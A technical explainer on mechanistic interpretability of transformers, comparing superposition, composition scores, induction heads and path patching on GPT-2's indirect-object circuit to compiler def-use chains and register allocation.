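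The writes of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2 with length 0.62. No reader can distinguish this from feature 2 alone being present in amount 0.62, because the stream holds the same vector in both cases. The network can tolerate this ambiguity because it is rare. With five independent features, each present 5% of the time, two or more occur together on about 2.3% of inputs. If each were present half the time, the figure would be 81%.

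### A stream of width 768

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are likely to be nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their cosine averages zero and is typically about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in size. Suppose that 50 features are present in amount 1 and a reader measures another feature that is absent. Its reading is the sum of 50 small contributions of mixed sign, which partly cancel, leaving a total that is typically about √50 × 0.036 ≈ 0.25 in size. Readers of features that are present get about the same noise, so their readings are around 1, give or take 0.25.

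How much this noise matters depends on how many features the stream stores. If it stores 10,000 and the noise follows a bell curve, a reader that counts anything above 0.5 as present will accept about 250 absent features along with 49 of the 50 present ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false positives to about 16 but misses about 8 of the present features. Widening the stream reduces the noise slowly, because halving it takes four times the width.

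Arranging the directions more carefully would reduce the average overlap only slightly, because random directions are already close to the best possible. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a lower bound on the largest overlap in any set of unit vectors, which is 0.035 for 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions. The same bound holds for the root mean square overlap. Training can still determine which features overlap. In the 2022 toy models, features that tended to occur together ended up nearly at right angles when there was room, and most of the overlap was between features that rarely occurred together.

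*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), like many interpretability papers, mentions that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width. An inequality in Garg and colleagues' proof implies that, among 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the chance that any pair has a cosine above 0.25 is less than 0.4%. Doubling the width squares the number of directions that fit under the same limit.

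When k features are present at once, their interference can add up. Garg and colleagues asked how wide the stream must be for every linear reading to be accurate to within ε, whichever k features are present. In the worst case all the interfering contributions have the same sign, so each must stay below ε/k. They prove that a width proportional to k² log m is enough for m features, and that linear readers can't manage with much less. Giving each reader a bias and an activation function doesn't change the requirement much. Nonlinear decoders that search for a sparse combination of features to explain the whole stream need only a width of the order of k log(m/k), but a component can't do that search in one read.

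For the example above, k is 50 and ε is 0.25, so every cosine would have to be below 0.005. The random construction in the proof would need roughly 1.5 million dimensions for that, while 10,000 would be enough to give each feature its own dimension. A stream of width 768 can make most readings roughly right on most inputs, but it can't guarantee them for every combination of 50 features.

The exponential growth also assumes that k stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out in the toy-model paper that if each feature has a fixed probability of being present, storing more features means that more are present at once. The number that fits then grows only in proportion to the width, with a larger factor when features are rarer.

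### From toy models to language models

Several outside researchers, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, reproduced the toy results, and the paper prints their comments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a solution that the original experiment had missed. When both features are important and often present, they can share the same direction, which makes them indistinguishable. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between the solutions depend heavily on the activation function. These replications confirm that the toy networks behave as described, but not that language models do. The paper describes the geometry as almost "too elegant to be true" and suggests that it may be partly peculiar to the toy setup.

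Liu and his co-authors measured overlap in the unembedding matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature whose direction is its row of the matrix. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, so a typical overlap is about 1/√width, as in the calculation for width 768. This is limited evidence, because more than 50,000 token directions in at most a few thousand dimensions have to overlap by about this much, and random rows would give the same result. The measurement does rule out strong clustering across the vocabulary as a whole, but it doesn't cover the features that a model computes in its middle layers.

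More recent work found that interference can help a network as well as add noise. Most of the 2022 experiments used independent features, but words in real text are not independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, each represented as a list of which of the 10,000 most common words appeared in it. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months arranged themselves in a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in nearly the same direction as "December". When "December" is present, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which is often right. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out.

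Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Related words formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions, and the clusters weakened at 800. They came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that real models align related features instead of keeping them at right angles, though only for a small set of features with matching human ratings.

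Constructive interference makes def-use chains harder to define. Suppose part of the value read for "Christmas" comes from a write of "December". If the model has learned to rely on this link, it is a real use of the "December" write, though an analyst who treats interference as noise would delete it. On a page about a December election, the same link produces a false reading for "Christmas", so the right description depends on the input.

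### Features that need more than one dimension

The circle of months also casts doubt on the assumption that each feature has one direction. Suppose a model stores the month as a point on a circle, with January at 0 degrees and each later month 30 degrees further around. February and December then have the same horizontal coordinate, as do April and October. A component that reads only that coordinate can't distinguish the months in each pair, so it needs both coordinates, and the month behaves like one value stored in two numbers.

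*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates the superposition hypothesis to allow for this. In the original version, the stream is a sum of many sparse features, each a single number times its own vector, with all the vectors nearly at right angles. In the new version a feature can be a short list of numbers, and a small matrix V_i places it in the stream. Two such features are nearly orthogonal if every direction in one's subspace is nearly at right angles to every direction in the other's. The read-out formula keeps its shape. If the columns of V_i have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the reader gets

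```
V_i^T x = f_i + sum over j ≠ i of V_i^T V_j f_j
```

where f_i is the feature's list of numbers. The new hypothesis applies only to features that are irreducible, which roughly means that an analyst can't break them up into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

It is less clear whether the months are one such feature. Prieto and colleagues got their circle from twelve separate yes-or-no features, one for each word, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features correlated in the same circular way, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. So a circle in a language model may be one cell that is two numbers wide or twelve narrower cells that overlap, and the shape alone doesn't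 distinguish them. The def-use chains differ between the two cases. If there is one cell, everything that writes a month defines it. If there are twelve, a write of "March" defines its own cell and also changes the values read from the "February" and "April" cells.

### How programs share storage

Programs also pack several values into one storage location, but without errors of this kind. *Bit-fields* put several small values into one word, for example a 3-bit number and a 5-bit number into one byte. Sub-registers such as AL and AH, which are adjacent bytes of the same register, work the same way. The values share no bits, so an instruction that reads the right bits gets exactly the value that was written, whatever the neighbouring bits contain.

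In the C language, a *union* stores several variables in the same bytes. A program might use one for a value that is sometimes an integer and sometimes a text pointer, which saves space because it never uses both at once. Each write overwrites the previous value, so the program must keep track of which variable it wrote last. Programmers often record this in a tag beside the union, but the C compiler doesn't check the tag.

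Some groups of features resemble a union. *Spectral Superposition* describes a model that represents "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three could form a triangle in a plane, and the other two could point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. If "rock" is present, the readings for "paper" and "scissors" are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, and the readings for "heads" and "tails" are already zero. Every reading is exact as long as each game has only one outcome. A sentence that compares rock with paper breaks that condition because both features are present, and the network has no tag to indicate this.

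*Register allocation* is the closest match. Compiled programs usually have far more variables than the processor has registers, so the compiler must decide which variables can share one. A variable is *live* at a point in the program if a later instruction may still read its current value. The compiler draws an *interference graph*, with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that are live at the same time. It then colours the nodes, with one colour for each register, so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Consider this fragment:

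```
t1 = load a
t2 = load b
t3 = t1 + t2
t4 = load c
t5 = t3 * t4
```

The variables t1 and t2 are live at the same time, so they need different registers. Neither is needed after the addition, so t3 can reuse t1's register and t4 can reuse t2's. The result t5 can go into either. Two registers are enough for five variables, and every read is exact. If the colouring fails, the compiler moves some variables to memory, which makes the program slower but doesn't change its results.

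Elhage and colleagues also draw interference graphs, with features as nodes. An edge in a compiler's graph means that two values can't share a register, but an edge in theirs means that two features already have overlapping directions, even though both may be present at once. Sparsity takes the place of liveness, but it only makes such conflicts rare and doesn't rule them out. When space runs out, the toy network has no slower memory to move a feature to, so it either drops the feature or represents it with more interference.

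| Way of sharing | What shares the same storage | When a read is correct | What ensures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-fields and sub-registers | Nothing, as each value has its own bits | Always, with the right boundaries | The layout |
| Union | Variables in use at different times | When the program reads the variable it wrote last | The programmer |
| Register allocation | Variables that are never live together | Always | The compiler's analysis of every path |
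| Superposition | Features that seldom occur together, or that help predict each other | Approximately, when few overlapping features are present | Nothing, though training makes large errors rare on typical text |

The compiler's guarantee covers untested inputs, because its liveness analysis allows for every path the program could take. Superposition relies on how often features occurred together in training, and someone can choose an input that makes the features interfere. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues computed changes to the input, no larger than a tenth of the average input's size, that made the interference from many small overlaps add up. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes.

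## The view that chains can be read from the weights

A compiler builds def-use chains without running the program, and its results hold for every input. Some researchers think the same can work for a transformer, because training fixes the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream. Even with superposition, multiplying a reader's matrix by a writer's gives the reader's response to whatever the writer adds.

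The main argument for reading chains from the weights is coverage. Much work on the internals of language models starts from chosen sentences. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) points out that the findings then depend on those sentences, whereas the weights can reveal properties of the whole model. Wang adds that such studies begin with a known behaviour and work backwards to a handful of components. A map of every link doesn't start from a known behaviour, so it can turn up links that nobody was looking for. Making the map also takes little compute. Wang's program maps GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Because the map uses the model's own heads and neurons, nobody has to train a substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly.

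Another reason Elhage and colleagues prefer to connect writers to readers directly is that they expect the stream itself to be unusually hard to interpret, because so many neurons communicate through so few dimensions. They also argue that an analyst can isolate the part of an attention head that depends on the text, which is its attention pattern. If someone records every attention pattern in an attention-only model (one without MLP layers) and runs the model again with the patterns held at those values, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, leaving layer normalisation aside. The heads' fixed OV matrices determine everything else they do.

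### Virtual weights

Suppose neuron A in an early layer has write direction w and, on some input, activation a. It adds a w to the stream. Neuron B in a later layer has read direction r, and since every reading splits exactly by writer, A's share of B's reading is

```
r · (a w) = a (r · w)
```

The number r · w is the *virtual weight* from A to B. Unlike the activation, it doesn't change with the text. The neuron in the earlier example had write direction (0, 0.5) and activation 2. The virtual weight from it to a later neuron with read direction (1, 1) is 0.5, so its write adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the later neuron's input.

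For two MLP layers, let the columns of W_O be the earlier layer's write directions and the rows of W_I the later layer's read directions. The product W_I W_O then has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the term "virtual weights" for such products, stress that they link any two layers, however many lie between them.

Virtual weights also make register names unnecessary. If Q rotates the stream, W_O becomes Q W_O and W_I becomes W_I Qᵀ. In the product, Qᵀ and Q cancel, so every virtual weight stays the same. An analyst can therefore say how strongly B reads A's write without naming where A wrote it. On a given run, layer normalisation divides everything B reads at one position by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between B's virtual weights.

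The product can't continue through B, though, because B applies a nonlinear function to its total reading before it writes. The effect of A's write on B's output therefore depends on everything else B read, so a chain of virtual weights has to stop at each neuron's input and start again at its output.

### Whole paths in a one-layer model

Attention heads have no such nonlinear step between their values and their output, so in a small attention-only model the products can run from one end of the network to the other. With one layer, the logits at position i are

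```
W_U W_E t_i  +  sum over heads h and positions j of  A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j
```

where t_i is a vector with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, and A and W_OV belong to head h. Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion. Each term is one route from a definition by the embedding to a use by the unembedding, either directly or through one head. The attention scores expand in the same way, into W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. Both matrices have one entry for each pair of tokens, so an analyst can look up which earlier tokens a head attends to from the present one, and which next tokens it then makes more likely.

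These tables explain some odd errors. One head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table pairs "in" and "at" with "keep", and its OV table pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay". No table covers all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found many such combinations in the weights. They also concluded that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

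With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where every step is clear but nobody can keep all the coefficients in mind.

### Three channels between heads

In a two-layer model, a head can read what an earlier head wrote. To see where that write enters, split the stream at each position into the earlier head's write and everything else:

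```
x_i = y_i + W_OV u_i
```

Here W_OV is the earlier head's matrix, u_i is the attention-weighted average of what it read for position i, and y_i is the rest of the stream. The later head's attention score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with the query at i and the key at j. Putting the split in for both x_i and x_j gives four terms:

```
y_iᵀ W_QK y_j                   the earlier head plays no part
y_iᵀ (W_QK W_OV) u_j            its write enters the key
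y_jᵀ (W_QKᵀ W_OV) u_i           its write enters the query
u_iᵀ (W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV) u_j      its write enters both
```

Elhage and colleagues call the link through the key *K-composition* and the link through the query *Q-composition*. In *V-composition*, the write enters the values, and the later head's OV matrix multiplies it.

| Channel | Product (later head's matrix first) | What the earlier write affects |
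|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_QK W_OV | How well a position matches a query |
| Q-composition | W_QKᵀ W_OV | What the present position matches |
| V-composition | W_OV W_OV | What the later head moves |

The transpose matters because the QK matrix reads keys on its right and queries on its left. Suppose the stream has width 2 and each head has a one-dimensional inner space. The earlier head reads along (0, 1) and writes along (0.8, 0.6). The later head reads keys along (1, 0), queries along (0, 1) and values along (0.6, −0.8).

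```
W_QK = [0 0]    W_OV = [0 0.8]    W_QK W_OV = [0 0  ]    W_QKᵀ W_OV = [0 0.6]
       [1 0]           [0 0.6]                [0 0.8]                 [0 0  ]
```

The key reads 0.8 of the write, the query reads 0.6, and the value reads nothing, because (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to (0.8, 0.6). Without the transpose, the formula for Q would give the K result again.

Wang proves that the last term adds no separate channel. Its norm, divided by the reader's norm and the square of the writer's, can't exceed the corresponding score for either K or Q, so the term is zero if either score is zero. In GPT-2 small, this normalized value was at most 35% of the smaller score for every pair of heads.

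In V-composition, two heads behave like a single head whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices and whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this combined head a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information forward by two positions. K- and Q-composition instead change an attention pattern, and don't reduce to a single head. In the earlier comparison with a load from memory, K- and Q-composition are like chains that lead to the address, and V-composition is like a chain that leads to the cell.

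### The composition score

A virtual weight between two neurons is one number, but a product of two head matrices has d × d entries. Elhage and colleagues summarise it with a *composition score*, which Wang extends to every kind of writer and reader:

```
C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)
```

R is the reader's matrix for the channel, and W is the writer's matrix. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine between the write direction and the read direction.

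For larger matrices, C² is an average of squared cosines. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a set of input directions at right angles to one another, a matching set of output directions, and a gain for each pair, called a singular value. Let the reader have input directions v_k with gains σ_k, and the writer output directions a_ℓ with gains s_ℓ. Multiplying the two decompositions together gives

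```
R W    = sum over k, ℓ of σ_k s_ℓ cos(v_k, a_ℓ) × (unit matrix for the pair k, ℓ)
‖R W‖² = sum over k, ℓ of σ_k² s_ℓ² cos²(v_k, a_ℓ)
C²     = sum over k, ℓ of p_k q_ℓ cos²(v_k, a_ℓ)
```

The second line follows because the unit matrices, each built from one of the reader's output directions and one of the writer's input directions, are orthogonal to one another. The third line divides by ‖R‖², the sum of the σ_k², and by ‖W‖², the sum of the s_ℓ². So p_k is the share of the reader's squared gain in direction v_k, and q_ℓ is the share of the writer's squared gain in direction a_ℓ. *formalizing composition*, a LessWrong post, derives the same sum of gains and cosines, and Wang proves the identity for the score itself.

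For example, in a residual stream of width 2, a reader might have gain 2 along (1, 0) and gain 1 along (0, 1), so its shares of the total squared gain are 0.8 and 0.2. A writer might have gain 3 along (0.6, 0.8) and gain 1 along (−0.8, 0.6), so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Reader's direction | Writer's direction | Squared cosine | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.259 |
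| (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.051 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.115 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.007 |

The products add up to C² = 0.433, so C is 0.66. Multiplying the matrices directly gives the same C², 21.64 / (5 × 10).

A score of 0.66 is slightly below chance for this two-dimensional stream. If the writer's directions point at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, because the squared cosines between one unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is favoured. C² weights these squared cosines by amounts that add up to 1, so it also averages 1/d whatever the gains are. For d = 2 that is 0.5, or a C of about 0.71. For d = 768 it is 0.0013, or a C of about 0.036, the typical cosine between random directions at that width. Elhage and colleagues estimated the chance level from random matrices and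 subtracted it. Wang's formula gives it exactly, along with its variance, so each link can be scored by how unusual it is.

The score is higher for links that concentrate on a few directions. Suppose a reader and a writer both spread their gains evenly over the same 64 directions. The writer puts nothing where the reader can't read it, but C² is only 1/64 and C is 0.125. If they share all 768 directions evenly, C falls to exactly the chance level. Wang defends this result, arguing that such a pair shows no selective alignment. *formalizing composition* describes a version by Nick Turner and Jack Strand with a different denominator. They sort each matrix's gains by size, multiply them in matching order, and use the length of the resulting list. Their score reaches 1 whenever two matrices share the same directions and rank them in the same order of importance, so both examples would score 1.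 Either version could be useful in a def-use analysis. C suits a search for private channels between two components, whereas the Turner–Strand score comes closer to measuring whether the reader can pick up all that the writer wrote.

### The induction circuit as a chain

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer attention-only model. Nearly all pairs of heads showed little composition. The exception was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads were *induction heads*, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

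Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name occupies positions 5 to 7, and a second "D" has just appeared at position 20. The circuit predicts "urs" as follows.

1. At position 6, the previous-token head attends to position 5, reads "D", and writes a record of it. The stream at position 6 now holds "urs" and the information that "D" came before it.
2. At position 20, the induction head computes its query from the "D" that the embedding wrote there.
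3. The key at position 6 reads the record of "D". It matches the query, so the induction head attends mostly to position 6.
4. The induction head's value reads "urs" at position 6, and the head writes it at position 20, along a direction that raises the logit of "urs".
5. The unembedding reads the stream at position 20 and predicts "urs".

Written as def-use chains, the circuit has five links. Only two stay at a single position, with no attention head moving information between positions.

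| Definition | Written at | Use | Reader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "D" | 5 | Previous-token head's value | 6 |
| Previous-token head's record of "D" | 6 | Induction head's key | 20 |
| Embedding of "D" | 20 | Induction head's query | 20 |
| Embedding of "urs" | 6 | Induction head's value | 20 |
| Induction head's write | 20 | Unembedding | 20 |

The composition score showed the link from the previous-token head's record to the induction head's key, and the weights also supported the rest of the explanation. For every induction head, the product that compares the current token with the recorded one favoured matches between identical tokens, and the OV matrix favoured copying. Elhage and colleagues judged both from the signs of the matrices' eigenvalues, and acknowledged that this is strong evidence of copying but not proof.

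They also ran the model on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and used the attention patterns to see what the two kinds of head were doing. They then gave it a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. To check that V-composition was unimportant, they froze the attention patterns and removed the paths that pass through the values of two heads in turn, which made little difference to the loss. So they used the weights to choose which heads to study, and runs of the model to find out what those heads did. When the present token has not occurred before, the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing, even though the composition score is the same for every input.

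The published diagram of scores contained an error because the team's software reordered the matrices in a product to speed up the calculation. Reordering AB to BA preserves eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. If A is [0 1; 0 0] and B is [1 0; 0 0], AB is zero while BA has norm 1. As a result, the software measured how much an induction head's query is built from the directions into which the previous-token head moved data. That quantity is large for exactly this circuit and hides other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the K-composition link is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction therefore supports the central finding but not the claim that the model contained almost no other composition.

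### Later evidence from small models

If a composition score tracks a real connection, it should rise as training builds that connection. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows a two-layer attention-only model of about 3 million parameters through training. For the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common short sequences, and the heads that would become previous-token heads and induction heads began to compose. Strong previous-token attention developed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and the induction heads began matching earlier tokens after step 8,500.

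Hoogland and colleagues conclude that training lays the foundations of the circuit before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This needs slight qualification, because in their measurements some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in the same early period. They also used composition scores to choose the circuit's first-layer heads, so the scores did not identify those heads independently. The later rise in token matching is separate evidence because it was measured from the heads' attention on random sequences.

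Small models also use channels other than K-composition. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a simplified language task. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Adhikari replaced such sentences with 60 short sequences of symbols built from six names. Adhikari then cut the link between the layers one channel at a time by subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values.

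| Channel cut | Drop in accuracy | Sequences out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | about 100% | about 60 |
| V-composition | 93.33% | 56 |
| K-composition | 26.67% | 16 |

The model depends mostly on its queries and values, whereas the induction circuit depends on its keys, so the three channels correspond to differences in how trained models work. The size of each drop is harder to interpret. A model that guessed between the two names in the sequence would still be right half the time, so a drop of about 100% means cutting the queries made the second head choose the wrong name nearly every time. The subtraction puts the head in a state that never occurred in training, so the drop may overstate how much information the link normally carries.

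Adhikari measured all this by running the model, and did not report composition scores. The scores might have been uninformative here because the stream and each head's inner space both have 8 dimensions. A head can therefore read from and write to the whole stream, and chance alone gives a C of about 0.35. The score works best when heads are narrow compared with the stream, as with 64-dimensional heads and a stream of width 768. Wider models meet that condition, but *Talking Heads* (2024) notes that the scores have been difficult to interpret outside toy models.

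## The view that a chain exists only for a given input

A neuron with a large virtual weight to a later component may write nothing on a given text, since many neurons are inactive on any one input. If the reader is an attention head at another position, it reads the write only if it attends to the position where the write was made. That depends on the text, just as the address in RAX depends on the run. On this view, a product of weights shows only possible uses, like the "maybe" consumers in a compiler's def-use chains.

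The softmax strengthens the argument. In the earlier example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 got weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with a score of 4 changes the weights to 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87. The first position's content and its key's match with the query are the same as before, but the head now reads about an eighth as much from it. How much of a write the head reads therefore depends on the content of every other position it can attend to, which the product of one writer's matrix and one reader's matrix doesn't capture.

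### Competition between table entries

On the strength of its token tables, Elhage and colleagues called a one-layer attention-only model an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram links the present token to the next one. A skip-trigram adds one earlier token, as in "keep … in mind". Other researchers objected that this is not true in general, and gave a task with only four possible strings as a counterexample:

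```
ACQT    ADQF    BCQF    BDQT
```

The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. Suppose each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the lead of T over F: a for A, b for B, c for C, d for D, and q for Q, which is in every string. Predicting T correctly requires a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0, so a + b + c + d + 2q must be positive. Predicting F correctly requires a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No table of skip-trigrams can meet both conditions.

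One layer with two attention heads can. The table shows how strongly each head attends from Q to each letter and what it writes if it attends there.

| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | very low | nothing | very low | nothing |

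If the string begins with B, head 1 attends only to that letter and writes nothing. If it begins with A, head 1 attends to the second letter and writes the right answer. Head 2 handles strings that begin with B in the same way. The entry that pairs C with T in head 1 has its full effect in one string and none in another. The objectors suggested that a head in a real language model might likewise promote related nouns in news articles but write nothing in Python files, where it would attend to Python keywords. They said nobody had ruled this out, but did not claim to have found such a head.

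Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared the QK table to a list of how strongly proteins bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, so predicting what binds requires knowing what else is present, but the list is still correct. He admitted that he had known about the competition but hadn't realised it could produce this behaviour. He prefers explanations that don't depend on a particular kind of text because they should still hold on unfamiliar text, where he most wants to predict what a model will do.

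The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics. The tables and the softmax together determine the model's output on every input. But an entry in the tables is not a def-use link, because another token can reduce the entry's effect to zero.

### Replacing one write for one reader

An analyst can log every write during a run of the model, but can't tell from the log alone which writes mattered, because all of them reached every later reader. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced a test called *path patching* in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It needs two prompts, an original and a variant that lacks the information under study.

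1. Run the model on both prompts and record what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give one chosen reader the stream it would have received if one chosen head had written what it wrote on the variant. All other heads between the two keep their original outputs.
3. Recompute everything after the reader as usual and measure the change in the model's answer.

Suppose the stream holds (3, 3), of which head A wrote (2, 0), and A writes (0, 1) on the variant prompt. If we substitute the variant write for the chosen reader only, that reader gets (3, 3) − (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 4), and every other reader still gets (3, 3). A debugger could do the same to a program by giving one instruction a different value of RAX without changing the register.

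When Wang and colleagues replaced a write, they recomputed any MLP layers between it and the reader, so the change could also reach the reader through those layers. A "direct" link in their results may therefore run through a neuron, and a def-use analysis would record that path as two links.

### The indirect-object circuit

They applied the test to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, which Adhikari later reduced to symbols. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. For the variant prompts, they put three unrelated names into the same templates so that no name was repeated.

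Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 heads that account for most of the model's behaviour on this task. If "When" is position 1 and the comma counts as a token, "Mary" is at 2, the first "John" at 4, "went" at 5, the second "John" at 10 and the final "to" at 14. The main links of the circuit are as follows.

| Definition | Written at | Use | Reader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads' record of "John" | 5 | Induction heads' keys | 10 |
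| Duplicate-token heads' signal that "John" is a repeat | 10 | S-inhibition heads' values | 14 |
| Induction heads' signal of the same repeat | 10 | S-inhibition heads' values | 14 |
| S-inhibition heads' signal to avoid "John" | 14 | Name movers' queries | 14 |
| "Mary" | 2 | Name movers' values | 14 |
| Name movers' copy of "Mary" | 14 | Unembedding | 14 |

The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, the repeated name) attend from the final "to" back to the second "John" and read what earlier heads wrote there. The name movers are three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. They copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition signal in their queries makes them attend less to "John". When the researchers replaced that signal along this path only, the name movers attended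 more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Much of the information passed along the chain is about position. When Wang and colleagues patched in the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs from sentences with the position information altered, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% of that amount. The heads pass on something like a pointer, which determines where the name movers load from. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the name movers load from a different position, with the same weights.

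Adding a sentence can also change which definition the model uses. If a sentence like "Mary had a good day" is inserted between the two halves of the example, both names occur twice. On such texts, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an added sentence and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

The circuit also shows that removing a component is an unreliable way to tell whether its output is used. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers. Judging by removal alone, one would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, but they supply most of the answer on an ordinary run. In a program, deleting an instruction doesn't normally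 cause another to compute the missing value.

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced every head outside it with its average. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. They also did not study the MLP layers, although the model fails the task when the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The table is therefore good evidence that these links exist on these sentences, but weak evidence that there are no others.

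### Which writes made a head attend

Path patching needs a variant prompt and many runs. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tried to find out from a single run which earlier heads had made a later head attend where it did. Simply looking for heads that wrote something the later head could read did not help, because nearly all of them had. So they split the attention score itself. The singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, which has at most 64 terms in GPT-2 small, turns the score into a sum:

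```
score(i, j) = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x_i) (v_k · x_j)
```

Each term is the product of a reading of the stream at the query position and a reading at the key position. To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella discard the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and are discarded. The remaining 9 and 5 add up to 14, which is close to the full score of 13.

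When a head put more than half its attention on one token, the number of remaining terms was typically 20 or fewer, and often two or three. The same held for 256 snippets of ordinary text. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one term, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Head 3.0 used a broad range of terms because it detects identical tokens, which requires comparing them in many respects. When these heads were not attending strongly to anything, they used quite different terms. A composition score can't show this because it averages over all of a head's directions with the same weights for every input.

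The directions that remain define a small subspace, and one can measure how much each earlier head wrote into it. Franco and Crovella began at the three name movers, kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the total, and repeated the step from each of those heads. Across 256 indirect-object prompts, about half of the heads on the most frequent links were in Wang and colleagues' circuit (precision 0.52), and they made up about two thirds of that circuit (recall 0.69). Since the circuit is known to be incomplete, some of the other heads may also contribute to the task. Removing the signal on a traced link nearly always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better, although the edits barely changed the direction of the stream (the cosine between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999).

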